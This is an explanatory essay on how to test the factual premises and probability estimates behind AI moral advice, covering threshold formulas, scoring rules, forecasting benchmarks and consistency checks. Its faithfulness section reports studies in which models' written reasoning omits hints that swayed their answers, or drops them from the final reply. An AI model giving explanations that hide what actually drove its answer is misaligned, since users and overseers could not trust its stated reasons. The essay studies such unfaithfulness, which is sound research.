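Most true premises in a piece of moral advice aren't worth checking. One premise on the mother's list was that the prison visit is cheap. If an auditor found that it cost forty dollars per person instead of one dollar, the advice would stay the same, because nobody who expected a visit to keep a boy out of prison would turn it down over forty dollars. The premise that the visit makes him less likely to offend is worth checking, because without it there is no reason to send him.

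That makes it a deciding premise, meaning a factual premise that would change the verdict if it were false within the range people seriously dispute. The definition needs the range because almost any premise would change the verdict if it were wrong by enough. For example, a visit would be a bad idea if it cost a million dollars, but nobody thinks it costs that much.

### The probability at which the advice changes

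Doctors have a similar problem when they choose between treating a patient and ordering another test. In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for how likely a disease has to be before treatment is the better choice, and it also applies to moral advice.

Suppose a nurse suspects that a surgeon drinks before operations, and she asks an AI system whether to report him. If she is right, a report protects his patients. If she is wrong, it drags a sober man through an investigation. Let p be the probability that she is right, B the benefit of a correct report and H the harm of a mistaken one, both compared with saying nothing. The expected value of reporting him is

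*p × B − (1 − p) × H*

She should report him if this is more than zero, which means that p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) > H, so the rule is

*report if p > H / (B + H)*

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H). This form gives the same number and shows that the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H).

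If the nurse sets B at 10 and H at 15, her threshold is 15/25, or 0.60. One adviser puts the probability that the surgeon drinks at 0.7 and another puts it at 0.8. Both are above 0.60, so both advisers tell her to report him, and she gains nothing by working out which estimate is closer to the truth. A second nurse thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as the first nurse does, so her H is 30 and her threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. For her, the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 determines whether she should report him.

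The two nurses have the same evidence and the same advisers, so their values determine which facts matter. A third nurse who believed she had a duty to report any reasonable suspicion would only need to know whether hers was reasonable. Listing the premises that decide a case therefore requires first asking whose values the advice is supposed to serve. An AI system that advises millions of people would need different lists for users with different values, even if they all described the same surgeon.

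A medical example shows how this affects the decision to check. Suppose a stress test would leave a patient's probability of heart disease at 0.98 if the result is abnormal and at 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor whose treatment threshold is 0.60 will treat the patient either way, so she doesn't need the test. If her threshold is 0.85, she will treat only if the result is abnormal. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two limits from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower limit, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test only if it is in between. Checking a moral premise has risks too, since the nurse may start a rumour by asking around about the surgeon's drinking.

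The formula changes when the harm falls on everyone, whether or not the action succeeds. A drug that prevents blood clots can cause bleeding in patients who would never have had another clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the risk of bleeding by how much the patient minds a bleed compared with a clot, then divide by the proportion of clots the drug prevents. The drug is worth taking if the patient's risk of another clot is above the result. With invented figures, if a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 4% of patients, the threshold is 5% for a patient who minds a bleed and a clot equally, and 10% for one who minds a bleed twice as much. This formula also applies to prison visits, because the visits frighten every boy. Doubling the weight on harm doubles this threshold, whereas it only moved the nurse's from 0.60 to 0.75.

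People often use thresholds without saying where the numbers came from. Many guidelines treat a five-year risk of another clot above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, it isn't clear how anyone calculated those cut-offs. They may include an unstated judgment about how bad bleeding is.

Varying one premise at a time can also miss premises that change the verdict only in combination. Suppose a report helps only if the surgeon drinks (probability 0.9) and the hospital acts on the report (0.8), and any other outcome counts as −15. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 0.72. Lowering only the first probability to 0.8 gives 0.64, and lowering only the second to 0.7 gives 0.63, so neither change alone brings the chance below the first nurse's threshold. Making both changes gives 0.56, and she should keep quiet. A careful search therefore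 has to vary some premises in combination, starting with those that are likely to be wrong together.

### What certainty would be worth

When there is time to check only a few of the deciding premises, they can be ranked roughly by their value of perfect information. This is the average gain from learning the truth about a premise before choosing, compared with making the best choice now.

When p is 0.8, the first nurse can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 units if she reports him now. If she could first learn for certain whether he drinks, she would report him only if he did, and could expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 units. Certainty is therefore worth 3 units to her, all from the one case in five in which she would otherwise have accused a sober man.

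| Probability that he drinks | Value of certainty if H = 15 | Value of certainty if H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Certainty is worth most when the probability is at the threshold, where the nurse has no reason to prefer either option, and less the further the probability is from it. At 0.7 it is worth 7 units to the more cautious nurse and 4.5 to the other, so the order in which people should check premises also depends on their values. These figures are upper limits, because real checks are never perfect. A nurse with p at 0.8 and H at 15 shouldn't ask around if doing so would cause more than 3 units of damage.

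This method's weakness is that p usually comes from the adviser. An overconfident adviser who puts the probability at 0.99 lowers the value of certainty to 0.15, so checking looks pointless in the case where it would help most. Before using the adviser's probabilities to decide what to check, someone has to establish how far to trust them, which requires a scored record.

### Swapping a premise

An AI system's verdict may not depend on the premises in its explanation, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any conclusion, and the reasons it gives may have had little to do with how it reached that conclusion. If so, people could check every stated premise and learn nothing about why the system gave the advice.

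A tester can find out whether a premise decides the verdict by changing it, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes as the stated reasons imply. Suppose the system tells the mother to refuse the visit because visits make teenagers more likely to offend. The tester writes a second version of her question, in which a large new trial has found that visits make offending much less likely. The tester then submits each version a hundred times in fresh conversations, because the same model can answer the same question differently. If the system advises her to refuse 95 times with the original wording and 10 times with the new one, the verdict depends on the stated reason. If the counts are 95 and 93, the verdict probably rests on something else, such as an objection to terrifying children that the explanation left out.

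A verdict may stay the same even when the swapped premise matters. A system familiar with nine disappointing trials may reasonably give little weight to one new trial, so the tester should also ask for the probability that the visit works and check that it has changed. A verdict may also rest on two independent reasons, each sufficient alone. Swapping only one then changes nothing, so the tester has to swap both together. It is also hard to swap one premise while holding the others fixed, because a system that learns that visits cut crime may also infer that they are gentler than they used to be.

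A tester can learn more by varying the probability in small steps. If the system's advice to the nurse changes from silence to reporting when p passes 0.75, the system is behaving as if H were three times B, since 0.75/0.25 is 3. The tester can compare that ratio with any claim in the explanation about how bad false accusations are.

The closest existing experiment varies how good an option is instead of how likely something is. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes "ladders" he built with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. Each ladder has seven versions of one statement, and a single feature makes each version better than the last. The models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair, reversing the order half the time.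 Improving a statement should never make a model pick it less often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, and a base model, which lacks the later training that produces an assistant, scored 10%. So a model can rank versions correctly by a factor when they are side by side, but fail to apply that factor consistently when comparing them with unrelated statements.

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, a group that includes Google DeepMind researchers, proposed something closer to a premise swap in *Nature* in 2026. Their paper is a roadmap for testing moral competence, which means producing appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, illustrates the idea with an example about lying. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but fine when it protects a surprise party,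 and the day of the week makes no difference. A test should change both kinds of detail and check that only the relevant kind changes the answer. Testers also have to vary the format, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question when it is asked as multiple choice instead of as a short free response. If a test changed the premise and the format at once, testers couldn't tell which change had flipped the verdict.

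### Whether written reasons reflect what drives the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, but people can rely on it to find the deciding premises only if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers call such a chain of thought faithful. *RFEval* (2026) gives two conditions for faithfulness that outsiders can test. The text must be a coherent argument for the answer, and changing the reasoning must be able to change the answer.

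In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that the user favours option C. When the hint changes the model's answer, they look for any acknowledgement of it in the chain of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

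Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The share of clues that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. It also depended on the kind of clue, and was 53.9% for clues that appealed to the user's opinion. This is worrying for moral advice, since people who ask for it often let slip what they would like to hear.

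A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. The mother usually sees only the answer. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, but they may instead leave it out because answers are short.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For clues about the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and models from that period differ so much that the figures may not hold for newer ones. The questions were also about academic subjects rather than what people should do.

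Planting a hint can show that something unstated influenced the answer. To find out whether the stated reasons matter, researchers have to alter them. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) did this for fact-checking with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill in a text in any order. The model normally settled on a verdict within the first few steps and then wrote the justification. When the researchers supplied the justification and let the model fill in the verdict, its accuracy was 97.1% with good justifications and 57.3% with corrupted ones. So the reasons could drive the verdict, even though the model usually chose the verdict first. Most chatbots write in order, so this sequence may not apply to them, but it shows why testing for unstated influences and testing whether the stated reasons matter require separate experiments.

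There is less evidence on moral questions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas from 13 models. Another model classified the reasoning by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% for people. Reasons and choices mostly corresponded, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, argued from high-stage principles but made choices that the researchers assigned to lower stages.

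Kasat and colleagues call this a failure of logical consistency, which is too strong. Kohlberg designed his scheme to classify reasons, and a person at any stage can defend either choice in most of his dilemmas. The study does show that the style of a moral argument is a poor predictor of the choice that follows it, but it doesn't identify which fact would have changed the choice.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable. It also examined reasoning from three models for signs of real checking, such as comparing the conclusion with the stated facts or reconsidering a first impression.

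### What benchmarks of moral reasoning measure

Nobody seems to have combined the two lines of research before mid-2025. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AAAI 2026 conference, surveyed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one collected verdicts, and 52 compared these with reference answers, usually from crowd workers or experts. 33 also collected justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the justifications grounded the verdicts.

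Only three of the 69 tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. The value-of-information calculation describes this skill, and a moral adviser could hardly do without it. A good adviser would ask the nurse whether she had smelled alcohol or only heard gossip.

The survey also criticizes nearly all the test cases for presenting the morally relevant details already picked out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the rest. Such cases are also less useful for checking facts. If a vignette stipulates that a drug will save five patients, the model doesn't have to predict the drug's effect, so the case can't test whether it would predict correctly.

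*MoReBench* (2025) grades the reasoning itself. It has 1,000 scenarios, and 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging what a model writes about them. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model marks which criteria the reasoning meets. On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those for weighing considerations against each other (the paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%). Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests barely predicted their scores on *MoReBench*.

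To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments scored about the same. This design suits questions on which reasonable people disagree, but it means that a high score is not evidence that a recommendation is right.

Lazar thinks the results make models look worse than they are. Nobody knows what a score of 60% or 70% means without human scores on the same task, and the philosophers wrote criteria instead of answers. When he and a colleague asked models to write the criteria, the best scored as high as 89% against the human-written criteria. Removing ambiguities from the human criteria also raised the models' original scores. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about single cases in text is either solved or solvable.

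Getting the facts right is a separate skill from noticing what matters. In a scenario about chess players who train with AI tutors, *MoReBench* faults Gemini 2.5 Pro for missing that relying on the tutors could weaken independent thinking and so hurt results at the next tournament, and credits GPT-5-mini for making the connection. Someone could investigate whether such tutors really hurt results, but a model gets credit for raising the premise whatever the answer is. Someone writing criteria for advice on prison visits in 1979 might well have rewarded advisers for mentioning that visits deter crime, whether or not they do.

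*MoReBench* doesn't score factual premises against what later happened, and neither does the roadmap from Haas and colleagues or any of the metrics that Snoswell and colleagues describe. The closest checks are for hallucinations and misread scenarios, which compare an answer with a text rather than an outcome.

### When the verdict shapes the facts

The threshold formula uses the probability to reach the verdict, but people often reason in the other direction. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people about invented dilemmas, including versions of the trolley problem, and about real issues such as capital punishment. The more someone thought an act was wrong regardless of its consequences, the less likely they thought it was to do any good. This is suspicious because the two questions are independent, as when an execution is deeply wrong but could still deter murderers.

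A correlation might arise because people who think that executions don't work come to see them as wrong. So Liu and Ditto also gave people essays that argued only about whether capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays changed readers' beliefs about its costs and benefits, despite containing no information about either. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto later called this process factualization, in which people construct factual-sounding justifications for moral views they already hold.

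*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence didn't support. For example, someone might feel obliged to believe that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. This may be admirable in a friend, but it is a bad trait in an adviser whose probability estimates other people rely on.

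Language models learn from text by people who reason like this, so they may have picked up the same pattern. There seems to be no published test of whether the moral framing of a question shifts their probability estimates. In the nearest work, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) found that social framing alone can shift models' moral judgements, including in harmful directions. A similar effect on probability estimates is therefore plausible, but a model could also change its moral judgement to please a user without changing its estimates.

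The missing experiment would be easy to run. A tester could ask for the probability that prison visits reduce offending in three separate conversations: one with no moral content, one in which the user calls the visits barbaric, and one in which the user calls them a father's duty. The evidence is the same each time, so the three probabilities should match. Even a small difference could matter, because a shift from 0.7 to 0.8 would change the advice for the nurse whose threshold is 0.75, and she would think the facts had settled it. Until someone runs such tests, users can ask for the probability in a fresh conversation before they mention what they are thinking of doing.

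## Scoring a record of predictions

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If an adviser gives prison visits a 20% chance of reducing offending in a county and the visits do reduce it, the adviser may still have been right, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. To judge the adviser, people need many such claims and a rule for scoring each probability against its outcome. They should choose the rule before the outcomes come in, since two sensible rules can rank the same advisers in opposite orders.

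### Why the usual scores reward honesty

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score. Let p be the adviser's probability and x the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for one claim is (p − x)², and the score for a record is the average over its claims. Lower scores are better. A claim given a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it comes true and 0.64 if it doesn't, and an adviser who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

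Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. Suppose an adviser believes that a boy has a 70% chance of offending again. If the penalty were simply the gap between p and x, an honest 0.7 would cost 0.42 on average, while claiming certainty would cost only 0.3. With the squared gap, an adviser who believes the probability is q expects a score of

*q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)*

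The report p doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when p equals q. The adviser therefore expects the best score from reporting exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The percentage of claims on which the adviser was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because it gives reports of 0.55 and 0.95 the same credit.

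The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. An adviser that believes the event has probability q expects a score of q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so the adviser again gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes.

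The two scores differ most on rare events, which matter a great deal in moral advice. Suppose an inmate has a 1% chance of assaulting a visitor and the adviser estimates 0.1%. That tenfold error worsens the Brier score by about 0.00008 on average, less than a hundredth of the penalty for saying 50% when the true chance is 60%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the tenfold error is about 70% as large as the penalty for the other.

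Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a set of 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event correctly but knows nothing about the 50% events has a Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% events scores about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. A mother worried about a rare event such as assault would still want the first forecaster. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to an adviser who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so a single clerical error could ruin an adviser's score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

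### Why calibration proves little

An adviser is well calibrated if about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a 70% probability come true, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, assess the same ten crime programmes, eight of which turn out to reduce offending. A gives every programme an 80% chance of working. B gives 95% to five programmes, all of which work, and 65% to the other five, of which three work. A is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. B is slightly off in both groups but has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.1225.

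The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that explains the difference. Group the claims by the probability the forecaster gave them. Then

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

Reliability is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true, averaged over all claims. Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that came true, averaged the same way. It is high when the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

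| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.1225 |

Anyone who knew that four in five such programmes work could match A's score without looking at any of them. A's predictions would not help a county that could fund only five programmes choose among them, whereas B's top five all worked.

In a starker example, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

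A less useful forecaster can be better calibrated. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Her calibration is worse, because 20% of her 10% predictions come true, but her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099).

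Calibration does matter when someone acts on the number. The nurse whose threshold for reporting the surgeon is 0.75 needs the claims an adviser puts at 0.8 to be true about 80% of the time. But poor calibration is often easier to correct than poor resolution. If an adviser's 90% claims consistently turn out to be true 70% of the time, users can read each 90% as 70%. No such correction would tell them which of A's ten programmes to fund.

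### How many predictions a record needs

Ten claims are far too few to show that B is better than A, because a couple of lucky outcomes could reverse the order. The efficient way to compare two forecasters is to give them the same questions and subtract one's score from the other's on each. Hard questions then don't count against either of them. If the differences have a standard deviation s, the average over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, that difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). The number of questions is therefore

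*n = (2.8 × s / d)²*

With a standard deviation of 0.2 and a difference of 0.02, this comes to 784. Halving the difference to 0.01 raises it to 3,136.

A difference of 0.02 is about the size of important gaps between forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, cite Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 0.121 for the general public. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.02 takes only 348 questions, because they assume a standard deviation of 0.15 and use a one-sided test for improvement. They also simulated forecasters competing against a market price over about 350 questions. Three had real information that the market lacked, and all three beat the market price, but none by a statistically significant margin.

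Few moral premises have hundreds of outcomes against which to score predictions. In 25 years, researchers ran nine trials of prison visits that met Petrosino and colleagues' standard. With nine questions and a standard deviation of 0.2, a comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.19, which is most of the gap between constant guessing and a perfect score. People can get more questions by widening the domain from prison visits to crime programmes in general, or to social policy, but each step makes the record weaker evidence about prison visits.

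Related questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A recession or a change in police recording, for example, could push all the results in a county the same way. Suppose an adviser answers 800 questions, 20 about each of 40 counties, and the score differences within a county have a correlation of 0.2. Dividing 800 by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, gives the equivalent of about 167 independent questions. An analyst who ignores this correlation will report far too narrow a margin of error.

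### Four ways a record misleads

#### The adviser chooses the questions

An adviser who picks its own questions can stick to subjects it knows and drop a forecast that is going badly. To prevent this, someone else can draw the questions at random from a list and require an answer to all of them. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark built this way. Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, and teams with AI systems get 24 hours to answer. If an answer is missing, the benchmark fills in 0.5 for questions from datasets, such as conflict statistics, and the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets. Karger and colleagues admit that using the crowd's forecast may seem too generous, since a poor forecaster could improve its score by not answering.

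A developer can also wait for the results and publish only its good forecasts. *Foresight Arena* guards against this by having forecasters commit in advance. Each forecaster publishes a scrambled code computed from its answers and a secret string. After the deadline it reveals both, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the answers haven't changed. This doesn't stop a developer from entering twenty systems under different names and advertising the winner. Even if all twenty were equally good and their errors were independent, after 350 questions the top scorer would look about 0.015 better than it really was. A public register therefore has to link every entry to its developer.

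A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but it can still encourage reckless ones in a tournament where only the winner gets a prize. Many political questions for 2025, for example, depended on who won the 2024 American election. A forecaster who treated one result as certain would have done very badly or extremely well, and when there are many entrants, the winner is often someone who gambled and was right. Testers can detect such gambling by scoring the same forecasters over several separate periods.

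#### The answers leak

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often backtest a model, which means asking it about past events as if they were still in the future. Backtesting would not work for prison visits, because the model has almost certainly read about the trials. In other cases, the answer can leak in ways that are harder to see. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester reused the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no.

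Search tools can also leak information from after the cut-off. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to the years before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the Capitol riot of 2021. Some pages change after their listed date, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. Instructing a model to disregard later events doesn't work either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell whether their knowledge dates from before or after the cut-off.

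A small leak of information about the outcome can make a Brier score much better than it should be. Suppose a forecast made without any leak would have been 0.6 for an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the score falls to 0.04, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows the general result.

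Zhang and Stadie also show that the standard check for leakage doesn't work. Testers usually compare a model's scores on events before and after its training data ended, and treat better scores on the earlier events as a sign of memory. Zhang and Stadie tried a similar comparison on five leading models, using only events from after their training. Four of them still did better on the earlier events, presumably because their knowledge goes out of date. To measure leakage, a tester needs outside information, such as a known cut-off date at which to look for a sudden jump in scores, or a second model that cannot have seen the answers. For a record that people will rely on, it is simpler to use only questions that nobody can answer yet.

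Even when the questions are about the future, a model with a search tool can look up a prediction market and repeat its price. Users may not mind where a good forecast comes from, but the model can't copy one for a question with no market, such as whether a particular mother's son will lose his trust in her. Scoring the adviser on how much it improves on the crowd's forecast guards against this copying.

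#### Someone settles vague claims generously

A forecast such as "The visit could be hard on him" will seem right after almost any prison visit. If the adviser or its maker decides afterward what counted as hard, the record will improve even if the forecasts don't. Writing the full question in advance prevents most of this, and the people who judge the outcome shouldn't know what the adviser predicted.

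Honest mistakes in recording outcomes also distort scores. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% when an AI search tool settled questions automatically. If 3% of outcomes are recorded backwards, events with a true chance of 1% will seem to happen about 4% of the time, so an adviser who correctly says 1% will score worse than one who says 4%. People can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of outcomes by hand.

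#### Easy questions fill the set

An adviser can look impressive by making easy predictions, such as that teenagers on a tour won't need hospital treatment. The usual safeguard is to compare its score with the score from giving the base rate every time, but this can fail when the set mixes different kinds of question. Suppose half the events never happen, as everybody knows, and the other half are coin tosses. A forecaster who says 0 for the first half and 0.5 for the second scores 0.125. Giving the overall base rate of 0.25 every time scores 0.1875, which is worse. The forecaster seems to have skill, and even good resolution, despite knowing only what everybody knows.

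The comparison therefore has to be separate for each kind of question. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found that a single model's scores differed more between topics than the overall scores of four Claude models differed from each other. So if two models answered different mixtures of topics, the difference in their averages might come mostly from the topics.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

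*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) identified another problem by proving that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to randomise. If the forecasts were predictable, an adversary controlling the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts would never match the frequencies. Choosing at random between, say, 49% and 51% prevents this, because the adversary has to set the weather without knowing which side of 50% the forecast will fall on.

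*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simpler example that needs no randomness. Suppose the tester only checks that the average forecast is close to the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% if his average forecast so far has been too low, and 0% if it has been too high. The running total of his errors never exceeds 50 percentage points in either direction, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency.

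In practice, following this rule means he predicts yesterday's weather again with complete confidence. In the place where it rains every second day, he would be wrong every day after the first, with a Brier score close to 1, and would still pass the test.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that he could also pass a very wide class of other tests. If a test never fails a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it, whatever the outcomes. The proof treats testing as a game against Nature. A forecaster who knew how Nature chose the outcomes could pass by reporting the true probabilities. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that a single randomised strategy does equally well against everything Nature might do.

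These theorems are less alarming for real advisers than they sound. The ignorant forecaster has to know the test and adjust to earlier outcomes, and cannot adjust if the tester collects all the forecasts before any results come in. The strategies can also be slow. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) report in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the calibration error of randomised methods in general shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of forecasts, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts.

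The theorems also assume that the test must pass a true expert whatever process produces the outcomes, as Stewart points out in a working paper on testing experts. They don't apply to a rule that fails anyone with a Brier score above 0.2, because such a rule would fail even an expert on fair coin tosses, who can't do better than 0.25. This is often acceptable for advice, since people taking advice on an unpredictable subject also need to know that nobody can predict it.

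Another way to catch ignorant forecasters is to ask for a whole theory in advance, including what they would predict after every possible series of results. Olszewski and Sandroni explain that some tests of such theories do catch them. Comparing competing experts isn't enough by itself. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) shows that if all the experts are ignorant, they can still all be likely to pass. For ordinary records, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend judging forecasters by the Brier score instead of calibration. A forecaster who knows nothing can make the calibration part of the score as small as he likes, but that doesn't give him the resolution of someone who knows which days will be wet.

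### Premises that take decades to settle

Some premises can't be checked against outcomes in time to help anyone. If an adviser told the mother that prison visits at 15 affect whether men are in prison at 45, she would have to wait thirty years to find out whether it was right. But testers can check today whether the adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other.

For example, suppose the adviser gives a boy a 40% chance of offending again before he turns 18. It gives him a 60% chance of going to prison by 45 if he reoffends before 18, and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Together these imply that his overall chance of going to prison by 45 is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%. If the adviser gives 30% when asked for that chance directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong, although the check can't show which.

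*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten such rules into an automatic test. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. The test measures each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. A forecaster who gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each should be willing to pay 60 cents for a one-dollar bet on each. The forecaster then pays $1.20 and gets back one dollar, so the trader makes 20 cents whatever happens.

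The researchers counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% probability and its opposite 60%. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the test of opposites 58% of the time and the rewording test 56% of the time. An adviser would fail a similar test if its probability for prison visits changed when the user called them barbaric.

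Forecasters that were more consistent also tended to have better Brier scores. This link was strongest for the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both, with a correlation of 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. But for opposites on the news questions, the correlation was −0.36, so more consistent forecasters tended to do slightly worse. The study tested only a small group of models, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting. They also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, to compare forecasters before the answers are known.

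More recent systems still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated questions related to each original one and gave them all to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and reconciled the numbers. This cut violations of logical consistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from comparing the evidence behind the forecasts rather than from making the numbers consistent.

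One comparison method eliminated the violations completely but made the Brier score 4% worse. Similarly, in the 2024 study, adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule made them more consistent on that rule but didn't reliably make them more accurate. Developers could therefore train an AI adviser to pass consistency checks without making it more accurate.

An inconsistency proves that at least one of an adviser's probabilities is wrong. If an adviser gives both an event and its opposite 60%, the two errors must add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever the true probability is. On average, that adds at least 0.01 to the Brier score per question, and this is known before the outcome is. Consistency doesn't prove that an adviser is right, because an adviser can be consistent about a false picture of the world. Someone in 1979 who believed the television documentary could have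 given prison visits a 94% chance of keeping a boy out of trouble and a 6% chance of failing, and worked out every other probability to match.

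## Checking what an action would have changed

The mother deciding about the prison visit gets advice that compares two options, but she will see the outcome of only the one she chooses. A scoring rule needs an outcome for each forecast, so it cannot score the forecast for the other option.

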